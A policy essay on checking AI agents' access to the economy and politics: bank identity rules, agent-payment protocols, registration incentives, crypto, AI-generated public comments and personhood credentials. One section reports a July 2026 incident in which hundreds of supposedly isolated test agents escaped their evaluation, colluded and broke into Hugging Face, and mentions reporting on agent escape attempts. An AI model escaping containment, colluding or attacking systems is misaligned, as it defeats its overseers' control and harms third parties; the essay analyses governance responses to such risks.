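Banks are the strongest existing check on who can take part in the economy. "Know your customer" rules require an American bank to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must normally identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who runs it. The bank must then monitor the account and report suspicious payments. Penalties can be very large. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

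If an AI agent can use an ordinary bank account, the bank has already identified the person who holds that account. The bank doesn't need to decide whether a thousand copies count as one agent, because it only has to know whose money they are moving. If a trader's sales agent cheats customers, the police can get the trader's name from the bank, and a court can freeze the account.

Bank checks don't always identify the person using an account. Criminals pay people to lend them accounts, so the name may belong to a student who needed $200. A cheated customer also can't get the name simply by asking the bank. Banks also protect themselves by dropping whole groups of customers that look risky. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a large firm that transfers money to Somalia, although it had not been convicted of any crime. A bank that feared fines over AI agents might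 refuse everyone who used one.

In their account of the August 2026 workshop, Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents and limits on the kinds of transactions agents can make. They are less keen on extending know-your-customer rules to the rest of the economy, which they call "onerous" and hard to apply uniformly. A furniture shop, for example, would lose many customers if it had to identify them as a bank does.

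### Signed agents at the checkout

Payment networks have started to build a second check on agents. One part of it is the Trusted Agent Protocol, a signing scheme that Visa (2025) launched in October 2025. Shops need such a scheme because they can't refuse all automated visitors. More than half of internet traffic no longer comes from people, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited by Hadfield and colleagues.

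VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop, or the company that runs its website, checks the signature on an agent's request against Visa's registry of approved agents. The request indicates whether the agent is browsing or buying and whether the shopper already has an account with the shop, and it can include payment details. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that a valid signature shows that the request is authentic and unaltered, but the signature doesn't show that the agent understood what the shopper wanted.

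This is a private register with a live status check, so Visa could revoke an agent's approval much as Hadfield wants a public registry to do. But it is one of many schemes. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, describes the framework as compatible with Google's payments protocol. In April 2026 FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on common standards for logging in and paying. Staff from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the login group.

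PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised shops in October not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. Payment companies seem to expect the same. A month earlier, McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reported that three of the largest were trying to make their systems work together. Visa released a new version of its wallet for AI agents on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, describes payment companies moving quickly while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money.

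### What a private list can't do

Visa's protocol identifies buyers' agents, but the customer who lost a deposit needs to identify the agent that sold to her, or the person behind it. The older parts of the card system are more useful to her. A seller who wants to accept cards needs an account with a bank or payment company, which checks who he is. If a table never arrives, an American who paid by credit card can dispute the charge and get her $400 back without finding the seller. The payment company may have to bear the loss if he has disappeared, so it has a good reason to check him properly.

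This is a serious challenge to Hadfield's argument, because it deals with the small frauds that are least worth suing over. But it doesn't help a customer who paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, a supplier who delivered oak on credit, or a dinner guest who was hurt by a collapsing table and never joined the scheme.

Hadfield also worries about "balkanization", meaning a patchwork of private schemes. An agent that one network expels could apply to another, which may not know about the expulsion. Common technical standards would let a shop read several networks' signatures, but the networks would also have to share their expulsion decisions, and they might disagree about what deserves expulsion.

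Private schemes can also be too strict. Amazon could refuse Muse because the shop belongs to Amazon, and Meta had no regulator to appeal to. A public registry would normally have to give reasons and defend its decision in court, which makes it slower but fairer when an agent has only annoyed a competitor.

### The crypto sandbox that hasn't become law

The CLARITY Act, a US bill to regulate digital assets, came fairly close to giving AI agents a supervised place to trade. It would have created a sandbox for firms to test new financial products and technologies, explicitly including AI. The House passed a version in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports.

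The scheme would have been small. According to *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Croke Fairchild, only American firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue could have applied, and each could have handled no more than $20 million of other people's money. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main regulators of American financial markets, would each have accepted up to 20 projects a year. A test could have lasted two years and been extended once by a year. Each firm would have had to say at the start which rules stood in its way and how it hoped to become a normal regulated business afterwards.

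A firm with an AI trading agent could have used the sandbox to find out whether the law would treat it as a broker. The sandbox would have admitted the firm rather than the agent, and it would not have covered furniture sales. Croke Fairchild also reads the bill as protecting wallets that users control themselves, even when an agent operates them. Those wallets are one of the main ways to avoid banks' checks.

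### When registering pays

A simple model shows when an owner would register voluntarily. Suppose an agent earns V a year if everybody will deal with it. Counterparties who account for a share v of those earnings refuse unregistered agents, and registering costs c a year. An unregistered agent then earns (1 − v)V, and a registered one earns V − c. The owner does better by registering if

V − c > (1 − v)V, which simplifies to vV > c.

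The cost of registering, c, includes more than the fee. The trader in the earlier example had an expected liability of $1,600 while hidden, but would pay $2,000 for the safety test once customers could find him. Registering therefore costs him an extra $400, plus a fee of, say, $200.

The last column below, c divided by V, is the share of trade that must be closed to unregistered agents before registering is worthwhile. All the figures are invented.

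| Owner | V | c | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with a reliable bookkeeping agent | $40,000 | $200 | 0.5% |
| The trader who would have to test his tables | $20,000 | $600 | 3% |
| A foreign seller who would need a local representative and insurance | $20,000 | $5,000 | 25% |
| A swindler who takes deposits for tables that don't exist | $40,000 | More than $40,000 | No share is high enough |

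Reliable sellers would register even if hardly anyone checked, but the swindler wouldn't register even if everyone checked (v = 100 percent), because a registered swindler has to give the money back and may go to prison. Checking can still reduce his takings. If counterparties accounting for 90 percent of them refused to deal with him, he would be left with $4,000 a year, and if his fake shops cost $5,000 a year to run, he would give up.

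It would be hard to get v that high. Suppose the law makes banks, platforms and other businesses check, and 60 percent of a seller's trade goes through them. Half of that trade might go unchecked because nobody notices that software is involved, which would reduce v to 30 percent. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that some agents sign their traffic while others work inside the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. If the seller can also replace half of the lost trade with sales to buyers who don't check, v falls to 15 percent. The developer and the trader in the table would still register, but the foreign seller wouldn't.

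Extra duties also discourage registration, because they raise c. Suppose the legislature made registered owners liable for every mistake their agents make, and published their home addresses. If this raised the trader's c from $600 to $4,000, he would register only if v were above 20 percent, so at 15 percent he would stay hidden. Confidential disclosure, as in the 2023 plan, and the workshop's pseudonymous identifiers both keep c low. A legislature that wants to attach many duties to registration would do better to set up the checks first.

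It could also fine owners who trade without registering. If they had a 2 percent chance of being caught each year, a $50,000 fine would cost them an average of $1,000 a year. That would be enough to get the trader to register, but not the foreign seller.

The same share determines how effective revocation is. If v is 15 percent, revocation costs the trader's agent $3,000 of its $20,000 a year, and it keeps earning the other $17,000. Hadfield's claim that revocation can quickly shut off an agent's economic value holds only if nearly everyone the agent needs is checking. That could be true of an agent that depends on one bank or platform, because a single refusal may stop all its trade.

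### Who stays outside

Foreign sellers who want local customers can often be made to register through the companies that handle their payments. A seller abroad who takes American cards, for example, depends on a payment company that could insist on registration. This check would miss a seller who gives advice in exchange for cryptocurrency, because that seller depends on nobody in the country except the buyers.

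Someone who runs a downloaded open model on a private computer sends no requests to a developer, so nobody can check the model's registration at each request. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that uses such a model only internally should have to check. Her 2026 paper didn't treat the open models of the time as frontier models, because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. Open models have improved a great deal since, and the best are now only months behind the leading closed ones. Checks on trade can still reach a person who uses an open model to sell tables, because he needs a way to get paid, but v is zero for a person who uses one only to write software for himself, because he deals with no counterparty.

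An agent that uses cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank either. Hadfield and colleagues describe cryptocurrency as having no significant barrier to entry, no identity layer and no way to reverse a payment. An agent could earn tokens for small online jobs and spend them on computing. Strict bank rules could push more agents towards cryptocurrency, which is one of the workshop's reasons for not making them too strict. Most owners will eventually want ordinary money, and the large exchanges that convert tokens into dollars must identify their customers, but an agent that earns tokens only to keep itself running may never need to convert them.

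The ordinary and crypto systems may also become more connected. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working with the crypto exchange Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402, which lets agents pay in digital tokens over the web. Shops might then ask for a recognised signature even for token payments, which would raise v a little.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would take little effort and would keep a well-made agent from entering crypto markets by accident. People could still tell the agent to use cryptocurrency, or retrain an open model to ignore the rule.

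Loosemore advises putting limits on the action when the agent can't be recognised. A bank can cap transfers, ask the account holder to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and allow time to undo a mistake. These precautions work equally well whether the request comes from a registered agent, an unregistered one or a thief with a stolen password.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Hadfield and colleagues begin their case for agent IDs with this incident.

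Registration would probably have changed little. Its main benefit is finding the responsible party, and investigators traced these agents to OpenAI without it. OpenAI has an address and plenty of money, and California sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The off-switch wouldn't have worked either, because it depends on counterparties refusing to deal with an agent. These agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no chance to check their registration and turn them away. They were also taking part in a test inside OpenAI, whereas Hadfield's registers are for agents that trade and models that developers want to deploy. A regulator could have suspended OpenAI's registered models afterwards, but that would have been a heavy penalty, and much of it would have fallen on customers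 who had nothing to do with the attack.

Another of the workshop's proposals fits the incident better. Hadfield and colleagues want AI companies to publish regular reports, perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave after testing. The reports could cover use inside the company, attempts by agents to escape, and signs that agents were colluding. If there had been smaller incidents before July, such a report might have warned regulators and other companies. A quarterly report can't stop an attack in progress, though, and the company would be reporting on itself.

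The paper's greater concern is a future attack by agents that nobody can trace, because someone has hidden their origin or because they have no human principal and are running on poorly monitored computers. Those attackers wouldn't have registered either. A register could still help if the companies that rent out computing power had to check it. The attackers would then need to steal or borrow somebody's registration before they could start, and investigators could begin with that person. That check wouldn't have helped in July, when the agents belonged to one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

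## Entry requirements for politics and public debate

An AI agent that only argues about politics sells nothing and needs no payment account, so it doesn't deal with the banks and shops that might check a trading agent. Politics has its own entry requirements, but few concern competence. Unlike surgeons, voters don't have to prove their competence, even by showing that they have read a manifesto.

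American states once gave voters literacy tests, which Southern officials used mainly to stop Black citizens from voting. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and nationwide in 1970. The remaining requirements mostly concern who belongs to the political community and equality among its members.

### One vote, but any number of letters

| Activity in the United States | Who may do it | How much each person may do |
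|---|---|---|
| Voting | Adult citizens, with some exceptions, nearly always after registering | One vote |
| Giving money to a candidate for Congress | Citizens and permanent residents | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 |
| Lobbying Congress | Anyone, though many paid lobbyists must register | No limit |
| Commenting on a proposed federal rule | Anyone, including foreigners | No limit |
| Publishing an opinion | Anyone, usually without giving a name | No limit |

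A membership requirement can exclude very capable people. In 2011 a federal court upheld the ban on political donations by foreigners with temporary visas after a Canadian lawyer and a doctor working in New York challenged it. Nobody doubted that the lawyer understood American elections, but the court let Congress exclude him because he wasn't a member of the political community.

Limits on votes and donations apply to each person, so copying software doesn't get around them. Someone with 1,000 AI agents still has one vote and can give a candidate at most $3,500, but they can now send 1,000 letters. Letters didn't need a legal limit when each one took up somebody's time.

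### A chatbot for mayor

Voters may ask an AI agent whom to vote for and follow its advice, just as they may follow a brother's. Britain also lets voters appoint a proxy to vote for them, but an AI agent cannot fill that role because a proxy must be eligible to vote. A proxy may act for at most four people, which keeps anyone from collecting ballots in bulk.

In Estonia the obstacle is easier to get around, because people can vote online, and about half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast that way. Voters use the same electronic credentials as for their taxes. If the furniture maker in Tartu lends his login to a tax agent, the agent could vote for him too. He is supposed to vote himself, but the election system can't tell who is using a valid credential. An agent with its own code and a mandate limited to tax returns couldn't vote for him.

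*The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) describes how Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor, openly promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. He had built the chatbot, VIC, on OpenAI's GPT-4, and would carry out its decisions as its "meat avatar". Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector and therefore a real person. The county clerk agreed, because VIC was not a registered voter, and put only Miller's name on the ballot (Laramie County, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, 2024). Miller won 327 of 11,036 votes.

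The eligibility rule kept the software off the ballot, but it couldn't stop an eligible man from promising to obey the software. A ban on such promises would be hard to justify, because voters are free to elect someone who promises to follow a party or a church. It would also miss the more worrying case of a mayor who secretly puts every decision to a chatbot.

Disclosure would fit better. A candidate who plans to delegate decisions to an AI could publish the model, its instructions and the names of those who can change either. OpenAI cut off VIC during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use, but Miller soon built a working replacement on the same service. Had he won, a company in California could have altered or removed Cheyenne's decision-maker without consulting residents. Miller has since announced an organisation to promote AI in public office, with humans as "the legal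 and physical intermediaries".

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI chatbot called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Until then, Diella had helped people use the government's online services. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that a presidential decree gave Rama direct responsibility for the virtual ministry. The opposition Democratic Party planned to challenge the appointment in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

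Diella has probably not decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who had seen no public evidence of autonomous decisions by February. Six months later, the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

The people involved with Diella have meanwhile attracted more attention than the software. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing for €1 million. She agreed to their use for a year in the original chatbot, not for a minister. The government maintains that her claim has no basis. Prosecutors also accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Diella's development isn't among the suspect tenders. ABC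 Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) calls the chatbot's first anniversary ironic. Rama still told the UN General Assembly a week later that Diella would make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

The people who write the software's instructions or choose its data can still be bribed, even if the software can't. The decree at least leaves a human whom parliament can question and dismiss. Before Diella judges real tenders, the government could test it on old ones, including some that investigators know were rigged, and publish how many of those it catches. A company that loses a tender should also be able to get reasons from an official who can reverse the decision. Both conditions resemble those of a professional licence more than rules about who may hold office, because voters never chose Diella and can't vote it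 out.

### Lobbyists who never get tired

American law lets anyone lobby, but many of those who do it for pay must register. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is an individual who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. An organisation with lobbyists on its staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The public can then see who is paying for lobbying and on which issues.

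Both thresholds measure human effort. Suppose a trade association has an AI agent send 5,000 tailored messages to congressional staff and answer their questions, while one employee supervises it for two hours of a 40-hour week. She spends 5 percent of her time on lobbying, and the agent isn't an "individual", so the association seems to have no lobbyist and no duty to register, however much lobbying the agent does.

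Congress could close this gap by counting contacts as well as hours. An organisation whose software contacted officials more than, say, 50 times a quarter would have to register and be named in each message. The register would list the organisation rather than its agents. A citizen whose own AI assistant writes to her senator about a tax refund should stay exempt, since she isn't lobbying for a client.

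The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. In 1938, a foreign government that wanted to influence Americans usually needed people in America to help. Now it can run thousands of AI agents from its own capital without employing anyone the department could require to register.

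The first version of a California bill to exclude AI from the legal term "person" covered the Political Reform Act, the state's main law on campaign money and lobbying, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The final version left that act out and dealt mostly with public records, meetings and comments.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

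Before an American agency adopts a rule, it normally has to invite comments and consider the arguments in them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later concluded that about 18 million were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Roughly 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that broadband companies funded. A single college student apparently submitted 7.7 million opposing repeal.

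The broadband campaign relied on marketing firms that attracted people with free gifts and used their identities. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) describes a comment submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The payment equals about 50 cents per comment in the campaign.

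The scheme did not require modern AI. Schneier on Security (2021), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed out that investigators had caught it because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments in the same quantities.

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for much of Southern California rejected a plan to discourage gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a lobbying platform that uses AI, although an agenda item usually drew only a handful of comments. When its staff wrote to a small sample of the senders, at least three replied that they knew nothing about the message. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

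CiviClick's chief executive has a different explanation for the numbers. According to Government Technology, he told a trade magazine that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database. Both accounts may be partly true, with some residents approving a message that software wrote for them and others never hearing of it. Three denials are too few to show how many residents were in each group. Residents near San Francisco also told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written comments submitted under their names, and CleanTechnica (2026) reports campaigners' account of similar allegations in North Carolina.

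A British service called Objector raises a different problem because its users are real people who mean what they send. It scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them and drafts a letter, a speech and a video. Its founders, a couple in Kent, had spent hundreds of hours, by their own estimate, opposing a mosque near their home. Objector lets other residents do this work in minutes, which helps those who couldn't spare the time but adds to the load on planning offices, which must read every objection.

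Agencies could treat arguments and headcounts separately. An argument about the price of electric heaters is just as sound if an AI agent wrote it or nobody signed it, and 20,000 copies of it are still one argument. But a board that wants to know how many residents object needs to know that those residents are real. It could read every distinct argument, whatever its origin, and count only the senders who confirm their messages.

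Even a small check would catch large-scale forgery. If a tenth of the messages were forged and the agency got honest replies from 50 randomly chosen senders, the chance that none of them denied writing the message would be only 0.5 percent. Doing nothing would also hurt honest campaigners. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, warns in Planning Magazine that each additional AI comment makes all comments less credible.

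### California's exclusion of AI

SB 1159, whose first version covered lobbying, became law on 30 September 2026. The legislature passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and it should take effect in January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems don't count as persons who may request records, speak at public meetings or comment on rules. People may still use AI to participate, as long as they don't participate much more than a person ordinarily would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part.

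The ban on pretending is the most useful part because it directly covers forged emails, though its section includes no penalty. The exclusion may change little, since, as the Assembly committee observed, no agency was treating software as a person anyway.

The legislature justified the exclusion partly by saying that AI lacks consciousness and "membership in the political community". Corporations aren't conscious either, but these laws still treat them as persons, and would presumably treat a company run by an AI agent the same way. The legislature's other reason, that software can submit millions of requests, is stronger.

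Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, so officials might have to invade a speaker's privacy to find out whether a comment came from a human. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could dismiss an awkward request by declaring the sender an AI. It was also concerned about researchers who use AI to ask many agencies the same question. A reporter who wrote to all of California's nearly 500 cities in one afternoon would exceed ordinary human volume.

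Agencies will also find it hard to tell who is human. The law lets them use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide. The committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they might expose a fake speaker in a video meeting, but most comments are text.

### Proving that someone is human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that show a website that its user is human without revealing who the user is. An agent identifier, by contrast, links software to the principal behind it.

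A resident would prove once, perhaps by taking her passport to an office, that she is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from that issuer. Her phone would then store a secret. When she commented on the heater plan, the phone would combine the secret with the website's name to produce a number and a mathematical proof that the number came from a valid credential. If she returned, the website would get the same number, so it could limit her to one comment. Other websites would get different numbers, as with pairwise identifiers, and even the issuer couldn't link the numbers.

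A credential holder could still paste in text from a chatbot or lend the credential to an AI agent. The credential limits how many times each human counts, much as an electoral register does, but it doesn't check who wrote the words. A campaign that wanted 20,000 false supporters would have to find 20,000 people willing to help. Paying them $10 each would cost $200,000, and some of them would probably reveal the scheme.

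The privacy protection has limits. The issuer knows who holds a credential, but not where they use it. Everything a person writes on one website carries the same number, so a single remark about their street could identify them as the author of ten years of comments. If websites routinely asked for the credential, people who now keep separate accounts for their job and their private life could no longer do so.

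Exclusion is probably the greater drawback. The Southern Californian air district has about 17 million residents. If 95 percent of them obtained a credential, 850,000 would have none, and they would disproportionately be people with no passport, no smartphone or a reason to avoid government offices. A government that issued the only accepted credential could also silence critics by cancelling theirs. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers partly for this reason, but one person could then collect several credentials and count more than once.

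A personhood credential doesn't show citizenship or residence. That is acceptable for comments on a federal rule, which foreigners may submit, but a local board that wanted to count only its own residents would also need proof of residence.

### Why a permit suits a shop better than a speaker

The village of Stratton, Ohio, once required people to get a permit from the mayor's office before promoting a cause door to door. The permit was free, and the village routinely granted it. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the requirement, and in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck it down by eight votes to one. The court suggested that the rule might have survived if it had covered only commerce and requests for money.

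A trader who waits a week for a permit loses a week's sales, but someone who wants to answer a false rumour on the eve of an election loses the chance to do so. The official who issues the permit may also be the person the speaker wants to criticise. A buyer needs the seller's name in case the goods are faulty, but a reader can judge most arguments without knowing who made them. In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

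Courts have accepted narrower duties, such as registration for paid lobbyists, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1954 because legislators have a legitimate interest in knowing who is paying to influence them. In 1984 the court held that the constitutional right to petition doesn't oblige officials to listen. An agency therefore has more freedom to decide how much weight to give unverified comments than to refuse them.

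These cases were about human speakers, and courts haven't settled how far the same protection covers AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But a person who publishes through an AI agent has rights of her own, and so do her readers. A law that made her register the agent first would be much like Stratton's permit requirement.

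The opposing view is that leaving speech unregulated no longer protects it, because listeners' attention is scarce. After the net neutrality investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James complained that fake comments were drowning out Americans' voices (WBFO, 2021). An official who spent two minutes on each of 20,000 emails would need 667 hours. If 200 of those emails came from actual residents, they would make up only 1 percent of the total, so residents could speak freely and still go unread. Bovell, in *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, suggests considering licences or tracking for agents that shape online discussion.

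This is a good argument for limiting volume and exposing impersonation, but a weaker one for licensing. A well-funded campaign could fill in the licence forms more easily than Margaret McIntyre could, and a foreign government would ignore them.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Operators can comply by stating clearly that the account is a bot, and they don't have to give their names, so the law leaves most anonymous speech unrestricted. It didn't cover the emails about water heaters, which concerned a board's decision rather than an election. Enforcing it also requires somebody to notice that the account is automated, which gets harder as the software writes better, and then to prove an intent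 to deceive.
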